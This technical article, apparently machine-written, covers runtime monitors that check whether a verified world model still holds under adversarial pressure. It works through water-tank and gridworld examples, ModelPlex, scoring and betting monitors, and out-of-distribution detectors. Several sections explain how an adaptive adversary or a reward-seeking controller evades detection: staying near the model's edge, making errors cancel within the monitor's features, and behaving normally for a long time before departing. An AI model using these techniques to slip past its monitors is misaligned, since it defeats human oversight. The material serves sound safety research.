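# Runtime detection of departures from a verified world model under adversarial pressure

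## The guarantee, the model it rests on, and the adversary

Runtime detection of model departures is a safeguard for automated systems whose safety depends partly on a mathematical proof. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller, such as an aircraft autopilot or an AI system that balances a power grid, will stay within stated limits. Any such proof needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment and how actions change it. A *departure* is real behaviour that the world model excludes or assigns the wrong probability. Once a departure happens, the proof no longer covers what the system does.

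Designers therefore add a *runtime monitor*, which reads observations while the system runs and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails, for instance when measurements stop matching the model's predictions. They also add a *fallback controller*, simpler than the main controller and separately verified, which takes over after an alarm. These protections are easiest to justify when departures come from wear, bad weather or a modelling mistake. They are much harder to justify when an attacker, or an optimization process inside the controller, steers the system into states that the model describes incorrectly while the data still look normal.

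### What a proof relative to a model promises

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of guarantee a general form with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its environment. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

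In symbols, let S be the set of states of the environment, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Here Δ(O × S) stands for the probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and P(…) for sets of them. The model gives a set of distributions for every state and action. A set with one member expresses ordinary probabilistic uncertainty, while a larger set expresses what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller lists possibilities without assigning probabilities to them. A policy π picks actions based on past observations and actions. The specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value, ψ(π, m). The real environment does not appear in this expression and enters only through the assumption that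 m describes it.

A water tank shows the same structure on a small scale, and later sections return to it. The depth must stay between 0 and 100 cm. This range is the *safe set*, the states that the specification permits. In each time step a learned controller, whose inner workings nobody has verified, adds at most 4 cm. Rain and seepage add some water that the controller does not command. The world model does not predict this unmodelled inflow; it only bounds it, at 1 cm per step. A gauge reads the depth once per step, and a fallback controller can take over and remove 3 cm per step. With x for the depth, u for the controller's contribution and w for the inflow, the model is

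x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with u(t) ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ w(t) ≤ 1.

From a depth of 80 cm, the water cannot pass 100 cm within four steps, because 80 + 4 × (4 + 1) = 100. This modest but complete safety proof holds for any learned controller that respects the 4 cm limit and for any pattern of inflow up to 1 cm per step, including one chosen by an adversary. But if the true inflow is 3 cm per step, the depth can reach 80 + 3 × (4 + 3) = 101 cm after three steps, so the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no error.

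An adversary who stays within the possibilities the model allows therefore gains nothing, since the proof already covers the worst of them. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest listing a class of possible behaviours and verifying the system against each one. A more inclusive model can weaken the guarantee, however. Raising the tank's inflow bound from 1 cm to 3 cm would cover the case above, but a fallback that removes 3 cm could then, at worst, only hold the level where it is.

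The room left for departures depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. They place a trained black-box simulator at Level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited at Level 3, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law at Level 4. Level 5 uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. This leaves no room for departures, but they do not expect such rigour to be available for, say, social phenomena. Even a perfect account of physics would leave gaps. For example, it would not supply the facts about human cells needed to tell whether a given molecule is toxic to people.

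### Monitoring the model, and keeping a backup

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose a further check during operation, in which the deployment infrastructure would look for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disable the AI system if it finds them. Disabling a system can itself be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car, so they add a trustworthy backup system that can bring the overall system to a safe state. They also suggest deploying a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless verification for the next period succeeds.

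In their example of an autonomous vehicle, runtime monitors check whether the assumptions about the vehicle's "operational design domain" (the traffic, roads and weather its designers built it for) still hold, and predictively start the backup action if they do not. The backup has a more restricted specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The backup's guarantee is therefore also relative to a model, and an adversary can target that model's assumptions too.

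Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out similar plans for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. One part was to build runtime monitoring of whether incoming data agree with the mathematical model, "especially the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof". Another was to train a backup policy with stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations, though with somewhat lower performance. Ammann explained in the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 that ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning strand, which included the backup policy, and moved the programme towards verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann keeps runtime monitoring as defence in depth and still describes possible applications with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

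A world model can be wrong about many things without invalidating the guarantee. The tank proof uses only one fact about the environment, the 1 cm bound on inflow, so an error about the water's temperature would not affect it. A useful monitor therefore checks the premises on which the proof depends. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a related point about vehicles: a system has to detect that visibility or sensor confidence has dropped and also work out what the drop implies for safe operation. Good average prediction is not enough for the second task.

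In the 2024 paper, the system switches to the backup policy when there is evidence that the world model is inaccurate, whereas in Dalrymple's thesis it switches when safety verification of the high-performance policy fails. If the model is wrong, verification against it can keep succeeding at every step while the real system moves toward an unsafe state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes this failure in robots that plan with a learned world model. A safety filter, which uses the model to estimate how safe a state is, inherits the model's prediction errors. It may then be too cautious or, worse, overconfident in unsafe regions. The paper proposes estimating the prediction error from live observations and correcting the safety estimate accordingly. However, these errors come from imperfect learning rather than from an adversary's choices.

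### What a small error rate buys

Critics of the approach object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and making assumptions explicit also makes monitoring possible, since an assumption has to be written down before anyone can check it. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because such a system needs accuracy along the path of its own plan, whereas a safety proof needs accuracy wherever the system might go.

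A third reply is that a model can include a statement of how reliable it is, and a footnote gives a simple case. Suppose the specification covers n steps, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the policy satisfies the specification relative to the model. Then the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

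If the model has been right at every step so far, the real course of events is one that the model allows. The proof covers every such course, so the specification holds. The probability that the model is right for n steps in a row is the probability that it is right at step 1, times the probability that it is right at step 2 given that it was right at step 1, and so on. Each factor is at least 1 − ε, so the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

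For an error rate of ε = 0.0001 per step over n = 1000 steps, the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, which leaves up to a one in ten chance that the guarantee has lapsed at some point. The bound is about 37% over 10,000 steps and 99% over 100, which is one argument for the limited deployment periods mentioned above. These figures are lower bounds on the probability of avoiding an accident, because a wrong model does not always lead to one.

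The product form requires the bound ε to hold at each step *given the history so far*. This condition may fail because model errors often come in runs, and after one error the next may be far more likely than one in ten thousand. If ε bounds only the overall probability of an error at each step, the chance of any error in n steps is still at most the sum of the separate chances, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − nε. With the same numbers that is exactly 90%, so allowing for clustered errors lowers the bound very little here.

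A change of policy can reduce the bound to zero, because ε is the rate at which the model is wrong *in the states that the policy visits*. Suppose the tank has an old return pipe, unknown to the modellers, which adds 2 cm per step whenever the depth is above 90 cm. Operators have logged a million steps of ordinary running, mostly around 60 cm, and 100 of those steps were above 90 cm. The model was wrong on those 100 steps and right on the others, so the measured rate is 0.0001, as in the example. The operators then install a learned controller rewarded for storing as much water as possible. It keeps the tank above 90 cm, so the model is now wrong at every step, ε is 1, and the bound is zero. Even a controller that spent one step in a hundred above 90 cm would reduce the bound for a thousand steps to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

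The log was accurate but described a different policy. A bound of zero means that the proof and the measured error rate together no longer give any reason to think the tank will not overflow, though it does not mean that the tank will overflow.

### Indifferent nature and deliberate search

Engineers estimate failure rates from experience, which works well for many hazards because the hazards do not change in response to the defences. A weak spot in a dam does not make storms more frequent. But an opponent who studies the system can target states in which the model fails, even if ordinary operation seldom reaches them. The risk then depends on whether he can get the system into such a state and what resources that takes. For natural hazards the relevant number is the average error rate over the states that occur, but for an opponent it is the worst error among the states he can reach, because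 a single one may be enough.

Computer security has long used this distinction. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrasted ordinary unreliable machines ("Murphy's") with a network controlled by a hostile opponent. They wrote that designing for such a network amounts to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They were discussing cryptographic protocols, which identify users to each other in perhaps two to five messages. Even though these protocols are short, researchers kept finding flaws in well-known ones years after publication.

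One of their cases comes close to a world-model failure. Customers of a prepayment electricity scheme bought a token at a shop and used it to load credit onto the meter at home. The designers protected the value encoded in the token but not the tariff code, so a fraudster could produce a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour that would keep a meter running almost for ever. Shops issue tokens with correct tariffs, so years of honest sales records would have contained no sign of the weakness. False tariff codes would be practically nonexistent until somebody had a reason to make one.

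Some cases fall between ordinary change and deliberate attack. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles without intervention from its test driver. The record suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. Human drivers who get used to such vehicles may start driving more aggressively around them, and the estimate might then no longer hold. These drivers aren't trying to cause a crash, but as they learn how the car responds, they create more of the situations that were rare in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues add that in openly adversarial settings, without a strong guarantee to the contrary, an opponent may always be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were.

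A proof's guarantee holds within its model, so an adversary searches for failures at the model's edges. This limits what runtime monitoring can borrow from reliability engineering. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary data is still useful, because operators can use it to predict how often the fallback will interrupt normal work. But a detection rate measured on chance faults doesn't show how well the monitor will detect departures chosen because it misses them. An *adaptive adversary* is an attacker or optimizer that knows the monitor and chooses its behaviour to avoid the alarm. Most of the difficulties in later sections arise from this kind of adversary.

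### Four adversaries

"Adversary" covers several quite different powers, and a protection that works against one may do nothing about another. Four cases are worth keeping apart.

An adversary may create real but unusual conditions without tampering with the sensors, the model or the software. In the tank example, he diverts a stream so that the inflow rises to 3 cm per step, and the gauge reports the resulting depth correctly. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, describes attacks of this sort that exploit what the model leaves out, such as contact forces, friction, delays, motor limits and people's movements. This is the most favourable of the four cases for the defender, because the departure affects true measurements and a monitor may be able to detect it.

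An adversary may instead corrupt measurements. The gauge might read 80 cm when the tank stands at 95 cm, even though the water may be behaving exactly as the model predicts. The error is in the *channel*, the stream of measurements that the monitor reads. A channel is trusted if the adversary cannot alter it. Anderson and Needham assumed an opponent who could change any message on the network. They conceded that this may seem extreme, but defended it by citing satellite television companies, which had lost hundreds of millions of pounds to such attacks. If a system keeps learning, false sensor readings can also enter the data it uses to update its world model, as *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* points out, so the attacker may distort the model as well as hide from the monitor.

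Third, an attacker can alter the plant, meaning the physical system under control, including its pumps, valves and processors. Suppose someone partly blocks the drain, so that the fallback removes 1 cm per step instead of the 3 cm its designers assumed. The fallback is not used in normal operation, so the depth, the gauge and the controller all behave as before. After an alarm, the fallback takes over, and an inflow of 1 cm is enough to stop the level from falling. Pirates did something comparable to pay-television decoders. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a message telling the decoder to disable the customer's card. Anderson and Needham report that in the "Kentucky Fried Chip" hack, attackers replaced the decoder's microcontroller with one that blocked this message. Formal verification of software does not prevent such attacks, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that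 attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

The last adversary is an optimizer inside the controller. It need not falsify a reading, damage a valve or intend any harm. The water-storing controller above is an example, because it went where its reward was highest and the model happened to be wrong there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of an environment as "exploitable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that the policy that looks better in the model is worse in reality. If policies may vary with time in any way, every pair of models is exploitable unless both rank all policies identically or one ranks all policies as equal. The theorem covers rankings by expected reward in environments with finitely many states and actions. It does not establish how large the loss is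 or whether training will find such policies, and a policy that earns less than predicted is not necessarily unsafe. Still, it shows that a very good but imperfect model cannot be counted on to rank correctly all the policies that an unrestricted optimizer could choose.

Real attackers can combine these powers. Someone who blocks the drain may also tamper with the gauge so that the level appears to fall as it should once the fallback is running. Any of the four may also be adaptive, though in different ways. A human attacker might read the monitor's documentation. If alarms lower an optimizer's reward during training, it may learn which behaviour avoids alarms without needing the documentation.

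## Testing the model's predictions against what happens

A consistency monitor compares the world model's predictions with later observations. It can expose a wrong model faster when the model predicts hard bounds than when it predicts probabilities. The tank model of the previous section bounds the unmodelled inflow between 0 and 1 cm per step, so a single step with 3 cm of inflow refutes it. If a probabilistic model gives a robot's move a 75% chance of success, no single success or failure contradicts it. Evidence has to build up over many steps, which gives an adversary time to act.

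### Deriving the check from the proof

For models that set hard bounds, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive the monitor from the verified model. Its running example is also a water tank. A controller chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the level x changes at the rate f until the next choice. The outlet can drain at most 1 litre per second, and the level must stay between 0 and a maximum m. In the verified model, the controller may choose any flow with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, because such a flow cannot overfill the tank before the next decision.

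The obvious thing to monitor is the safety condition itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, but that alarm would sound only after the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead look at pairs of successive states and ask whether the model contains at least one run that leads from the earlier state to the later one. Before deployment, a theorem prover turns this question into plain arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly during operation. Let x be the earlier level, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the level, flow and elapsed time at the later reading. The condition for the tank is then

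−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The first part holds if the controller chose a flow that the verified model permits. The equation requires the new level to equal the old level plus flow times elapsed time. The rest excludes negative levels and a controller that reacts too late. It is easy to make mistakes when writing such conditions by hand. For example, the model resets its clock to zero at the start of each cycle, so a programmer might write t⁺ = 0, even though time has passed by the later reading.

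The method yields three monitors. A model monitor checks each observed transition against the full condition. A controller monitor checks the unverified controller's chosen action before it takes effect, and substitutes a verified action if the model does not permit the choice. A prediction monitor checks whether the chosen action could make the system unsafe before the next check if reality deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

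In the tank from the previous section, the model monitor subtracts the controller's contribution from the change in depth and raises an alarm unless the remainder is between 0 and 1 cm. Suppose the adversary diverts a stream, raising the inflow to 3 cm per step. In the first step, the depth rises from 80 to 87 cm. The controller added 4 cm, so the remainder is 3 cm and the monitor raises an alarm. The fallback then removes 3 cm per step, which holds the depth at 87 cm. Without the monitor, the tank could have overflowed two steps later.

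If the readings are accurate and include every variable in the proof, an adversary who passes the check at every step has stayed within behaviour the proof already covers, so this check is close to the best possible form of detection.

The alarm can still come too late if a single step is enough to do the damage. At a depth of 95 cm, the model permits the controller to add 4 cm, since 95 + 4 + 1 = 100. With an inflow of 3 cm, the depth reaches 102 cm, and the model monitor detects the departure only after the overflow. A prediction monitor that allowed for an inflow of up to 3 cm would have limited the controller to 2 cm, but it would not have prevented an overflow with an inflow of 10 cm. Mitsch and Platzer accept that if reality can differ from the model by any amount, no safety guarantee is possible and the fallback is only a best effort. They also need a bound on the deviation because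 the monitor checks the level only when sensors take readings, and the level might leave the safe range and return between readings. When there is an adversary, such a bound is an assumption about what the adversary can do.

ModelPlex monitors resemble those in the Simplex architecture, an older design that switches from an untrusted controller to a verified one. Unlike Simplex monitors, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), they come with proofs of correctness and check the whole model, including the physics as well as the control decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the controller and monitors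 on commodity robots. The remaining assumption is that the model describes the physical surroundings faithfully, and the monitors check this during operation.

Real readings contain noise, however, so a monitor has to tolerate some difference between the predicted and the measured level, and an attacker can hide small deviations within that tolerance. When the model includes noise or chance, the monitor has to test whether a series of observations is believable instead of whether an observation is possible.

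### Scoring the model's forecasts

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, judge a probabilistic model much as one would judge a weather forecaster. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next state, the monitor observes which state occurs, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. One such rule is the Brier score,

ℓ(y, x) = Σ (y(x′) − 1{x′ = x})²,

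where y is the forecast, x is the state that occurred, the sum runs over all states x′, and 1{x′ = x} is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The score lies between 0 and 2, and lower is better. The rule is "proper", which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

The monitor averages the scores so far and puts an interval around the average. The interval estimates the average *expected* score, which nobody can compute directly because it depends on the true probabilities. After t steps the interval extends on either side by

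(√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g) / t, with g = 2 log(π log N / √6) + log(2/δ).

Here σ is the range of the score (2 for the Brier score), and N is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value *at every step of the run*. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one step chosen in advance, and if someone checks it after every step, it will eventually miss the true value. The every-step guarantee does not require the environment to behave the same way over time, so it also holds when an adversary controls the environment.

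A good score alone does not show that the model is right. Suppose lower scores are better and the model gives a robot's move a 75% chance of success. A success then scores 0.125 and a failure 1.125, so the expected score is 0.375 if the model is right. If the move really succeeds 95% of the time, the expected score improves to 0.175 even though the model is now wrong, because the outcome has become more predictable. Properness guarantees only that a forecast of 95% would have done better still, with an expected score of 0.095. An operator who watched only for bad scores would miss any departure that makes the world more predictable. The average score therefore needs to be compared with a reference value, such as the score expected if the model is right.

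Henzinger and colleagues also offer a differential monitor, which tracks the difference in score between the model and a reference model. They tested it on eight Markov chains (systems that move between states with fixed probabilities) from PRISM, a standard benchmark suite for probabilistic verification. Each model was a corrupted copy of the true chain. One corruption replaced each probability with its reciprocal and rescaled, so that rare transitions became common. With the true chain as the reference, the monitor identified these models as worse after 29 to 52 observations on average. A milder corruption added random noise of up to 0.05 to the transition probabilities. The monitor then reached a verdict after 71 to 105 observations for five chains, but reached none within 1,000 steps for the other three.

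Those three were the smallest chains, with 4, 4 and 13 states, probably because the experimenters added noise to every entry in the transition table, including transitions that never happen in the true chain. In a chain with thousands of states, so many small additions outweigh the original probabilities. The quick verdicts were therefore on models that were badly wrong, while small errors, which an adversary with a choice will prefer to cause, went undetected.

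### Betting against the model

An interval for the average score is not yet a test of whether the model is right, as Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, point out. Their monitors provide such a test in the form of a betting game. As in the general definition of a world model, the model allows a set of probability distributions for the next state. An imaginary bettor starts with wealth 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Before each observation he announces a payoff e(x) ≥ 0 for every possible next state x. The bet is *fair* if

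Σ p(x)·e(x) ≤ 1 for every distribution p that the model allows.

If state x occurs, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by e(x). After t steps, his wealth W(t) is the product of t payoffs, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as W(t) ≥ 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

If the model is right, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most α, however long it runs. This follows from Ville's inequality. No sequence of fair bets can raise the bettor's expected wealth above 1, even if he stops as soon as he holds 1/α. Let P be the probability that he gets that far. His expected wealth is then at least P × 1/α, and since it cannot exceed 1, P is at most α. The bettor may choose each bet based on everything that has happened so far, because the proof depends only on each bet being fair when he makes it.

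The guarantee covers only false alarms. A bettor who always chooses e(x) = 1 makes only fair bets, so his monitor satisfies the bound for every α. But his wealth never changes, so the monitor misses every departure. More generally, a certified false-alarm rate of 5% doesn't show how many departures a monitor will detect. That depends on how well the bets fit the departure, which an adaptive adversary chooses.

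### How long an alarm takes

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a line of cells. It tries to move left or right, and if a move fails, it slips one cell in the opposite direction. The model assumes that a move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, and moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95.

Suppose the robot always moves right, and the monitor always uses a bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure. The bet is fair, because the most favourable distribution in the model gives 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. Since wealth is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers the sum grows at its average rate. With natural logarithms, the average gain per step is

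0.95 × log 1.1 + 0.05 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.045.

The alarm threshold is log 20 ≈ 3.0, so reaching it takes about 3.0/0.045 ≈ 67 steps. A bet can have an expected payoff above 1 and still fail to trigger the alarm. For example, a bet that pays 1/0.85 on success and nothing on failure has an expected payoff of 1.12 in the wind, but the first slip permanently reduces the bettor's wealth to zero.

If the adversary now weakens the wind so that moves succeed with probability 0.90, the behaviour is still outside the model, but the average logarithmic gain of the same bet is 0.90 × log 1.1 + 0.10 × log 0.4 ≈ −0.006. The wealth therefore tends towards zero, and an alarm is not guaranteed, though a lucky run of successes may still cause one. At a true rate of 0.90, the wealth raised to the power 0.13 is a fair game, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of reaching 20 to about 20^(−0.13), or two in three.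 At a rate of 0.88, the same method gives a chance below one in five.

A better-chosen bet does detect the weaker wind. If q is the true distribution and p* is the distribution in the model closest to it, the fair bet with the fastest growth pays q(x)/p*(x). Against 0.90 it pays 0.90/0.85 ≈ 1.06 on success and 0.10/0.15 ≈ 0.67 on failure. Its average gain per step is

D = Σ q(x)·log(q(x)/p*(x)),

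which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the statistical distance between two distributions. For a rate of 0.90, D is about 0.011, so the alarm takes about 3.0/0.011 ≈ 275 steps. In general the *detection delay*, the time between the start of a departure and the alarm, is about log(1/α)/D.

| True success rate | Fixed bet (1.1 or 0.4): gain per step | Best bet: gain per step | Best bet: steps to alarm at α = 0.05 |
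|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 59 |
| 0.90 | −0.006 | 0.011 | 275 |
| 0.88 | −0.026 | 0.0037 | 800 |
| 0.86 | −0.046 | 0.0004 | 7,500 |

Near the edge of the model, D shrinks with the square of the distance from the edge, so halving the departure roughly quadruples the delay. A better statistical method cannot remove this delay. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, for any monitor there is a betting monitor with the same false-alarm guarantee that alarms at least as early, whatever happens. No fair bet gains more than D per step on average, and the log-wealth has to reach log(1/α), so the average delay is at least log(1/α)/D. Tolerating more false alarms helps only moderately. Against a rate of 0.90, the best bet needs about 630 steps for α = 0.001 and still about 64 for α = 0.5, which allows up to half of the monitors on a correct model to eventually raise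 a false alarm.

An adversary who can reach his goal in 100 steps at a rate of 0.90 will therefore usually finish first, even against a monitor built with advance knowledge of his actions. Eventual detection does not help the defender in such a case. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system in which a visible signal always follows a hidden error, so an observer always learns of the error eventually. But the system may first produce normal-looking output for any finite number of steps, so the delay has no bound. An adversary who controls how long the normal output lasts can make it last longer than his attack.

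### Errors that the monitor's features hide

The delays in the table are for a monitor that bets using the true probabilities. A real monitor has to learn good bets from *features*, the information about each step that its betting rule uses. Kurečka and colleagues compared several choices of features on a line of 13 cells, with the same wind and a robot that tries to move left 90% of the time. A reference monitor given the true probabilities raised the alarm after about 130 steps on average, close to the formula's 124.

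A transition-wise monitor estimates the probabilities for each cell on its own. It can in principle learn any departure, but it has to learn the effect of the same wind separately in every cell, and it took about 2,100 steps. A score-based monitor, adapted from the work of Henzinger and colleagues, uses only the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome. It has far fewer parameters to learn and took about 1,200 steps. A third monitor also used the cells' coordinates, so it could bet directly on outcomes further right than predicted, and it took about 350 steps.

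The score-based monitor fails completely if the robot chooses left and right equally often. Moves to the right fail 5% of the time and moves to the left 45% of the time, both well outside the 15% to 35% that the model allows. But the average over all moves is 25%, which is what the model predicts at the centre of its range. Since the monitor does not distinguish left from right, no bet available to it can gain, however much data it collects.

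The errors cancelled by accident here, but an adversary who knows which features the monitor uses can make them cancel deliberately. For example, he might push the robot towards a hazard when it is near one and in the opposite direction elsewhere, so that the overall frequencies stay as predicted.

Two possible replies are to use richer features and to let the bets adapt. For the second, Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that runs 300 bettors side by side, each with a different fixed way of turning features into bets, and raises an alarm when their average wealth reaches 1/α. An average of fair games is still a fair game, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The bettors whose bets suit the departure soon make up most of the average. They prove that the log-wealth of an idealized version, with infinitely many bettors, falls behind that of any single betting rule of this kind by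 an amount that grows only with the logarithm of time. The result holds for every sequence of observations, including one that an adversary has picked.

A guarantee relative to a family of betting rules is of little use if every rule in the family does badly. Suppose the robot always moves right and the adversary makes the success probability alternate between 0.95 and 0.55. Every step violates the model, but the average is 0.75, which is consistent with it. Any bettor who offers the same payoffs on odd and even steps therefore gains nothing in the long run, and neither does a mixture of such bettors. Adding a feature for odd and even steps would expose this pattern, but the adversary could then switch to another. Each added feature also gives the monitor more to learn, so it detects simple departures more slowly.

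Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 monitoring cases over 23 environments, 18 of them Markov chains from PRISM benchmark families and five of them gridworlds with wind. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with α = 0.05. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148 cases where the model was correct, as the theory requires.

The detection results varied much more. Across the cases with a changed model, the mixture monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which the reference monitor with full knowledge raised an alarm, while the score-based monitor missed 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. By subtraction, the reference monitor raised no alarm in roughly one in ten of the runs where the model was wrong, so the true miss rates are higher. Features mattered most in the gridworlds, where the mixture monitor with coordinates detected the change in nearly twice as many runs as the same monitor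 without them, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise one. A score-based version using the Brier score missed 93% of the gridworld runs.

All of these departures were random or followed a fixed procedure, so the results don't show how often an adaptive adversary would escape detection. The departures were also present from the first step of each run, so the monitors were not tested on departures that begin partway through.

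### A departure after a long honest record

An average over the whole history changes slowly once the history is long. Suppose the model predicts a success probability of exactly 0.75 and the true probability changes to 0.95, which lowers the expected Brier score from 0.375 to 0.175. If we ignore chance fluctuations and use the interval of Henzinger and colleagues with δ = 0.05, the monitor can exclude 0.375 after about 165 steps when the departure is present from the start. After 10,000 steps that match the model, it needs about 1,050 steps of departure, and after 100,000 it needs about 3,100. The interval remains correct throughout because the average over the whole history has changed very little. An adversary can therefore delay detection by behaving as the model predicts for a long time before departing from it.

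Weighted scores partly solve this problem. Henzinger and colleagues let the designer give some predictions and outcomes more weight than others. They tested this on a small chain in which, according to the model, the system can never leave a set of safe states once it has entered. If the real system can leave that set, the safety proof fails, however rare the exit is. A monitor that gave full weight to transitions out of the set, and little to the rest, detected the difference between the model and the true system earlier than an unweighted one. Weights also reduce dilution when the dangerous states are rare. If only moves near a hazard count, and the honest record contains 100 of them among 10,000 steps, the delay in the calculation above falls from 1,050 steps to about 230 steps near the hazard.

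The designer has to know in advance where the model's accuracy matters most. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to derive the weights from a safety specification. If the weights are badly chosen, the proof may depend on a premise about a state where the monitor gives little weight to errors, and an adversary who knows the weights can attack there.

Betting monitors have a similar problem, since a bettor who bets against a correct model loses money. The bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 or 0.4 loses about 0.158 in log-wealth per step when the true success probability is 0.75. After 1,000 steps on which the model is correct, the bettor would need about 3,500 steps of strong wind to recover the initial wealth. Mixing many bettors does not solve this, because those whose bets would profit from the wind have lost most of their money by the time it starts, and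 those who still have their money hardly bet.

A better remedy is to let new bettors join with fresh money. Kurečka and colleagues note that their wealth processes can also be used to build "e-detectors", which monitor for departures that begin at an unknown time. In a simple version, a new bettor with wealth 1 starts at every step, and the alarm sounds when the bettors' total wealth reaches a threshold. Losses from the time when the model was still correct then no longer delay the alarm. The guarantee is weaker, however, because such a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is correct. The designer can promise only a minimum average time until that happens. To promise 10,000 steps, the designer has to raise the threshold from 20 to 10,000. The best bet against a success rate of 0.90 then needs up to about 845 steps, roughly three times as many as before.

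## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and inputs built to look familiar

A consistency monitor can raise an alarm only after an observation contradicts a prediction. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* can act earlier because it uses only the input. It scores how much the input differs from the training or calibration data, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a car that slows down when there is fog over the road. Such a car slows down before any prediction about the fog has failed.

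An unfamiliar input is only indirect evidence that the world model is wrong, because the model may still describe it correctly. The model may also be wrong about a familiar input, and an adversary can alter an unfamiliar input until the detector scores it as familiar.

### How the scores work

Most published detectors work with an image classifier, a neural network that computes a number f_k(x), called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

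p_k(x) = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ e^(f_l(x)), where the sum runs over all classes l.

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the classifier's confidence. It measures how clearly one known class stands out from the others, which is not quite the same as how familiar the input is. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) illustrates the difference with a photo of a chimpanzee and a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. None of the classes is an ape, but the ten probabilities have to add up to 1, so the classifier has no way to output "none of these". With ordinary training, its confidence on the chimpanzee photo was too high.

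The *energy* score is, up to its sign, log Σ e^(f_k(x)). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also reflects their overall size, and so how strongly the network responds to the input. For example, one logit of 10 and nine of 0 give a confidence of 99.96%, and so do one logit of 2 and nine of −8, but the energy scores are about 10 and 2.

Distance scores use the network's *features*, the list of numbers z that it computes just before the logits. The designer calculates the mean μ_k of the training features for each class, and a covariance matrix C that describes how the features usually vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* is the smallest value, over all classes, of

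(z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

With a single feature and a single class, this score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If the depth in the water tank from the earlier sections has a mean of 60 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, a reading of 85 cm scores 2.5² = 6.25. The score measures how far the network's features for an input are from its features for the training data, so it can't detect a difference that the features leave out.

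Another approach trains a generative model, which assigns a probability density, or likelihood, to each whole input. The likelihood measures how common such inputs are according to the model, and inputs with a low likelihood are flagged.

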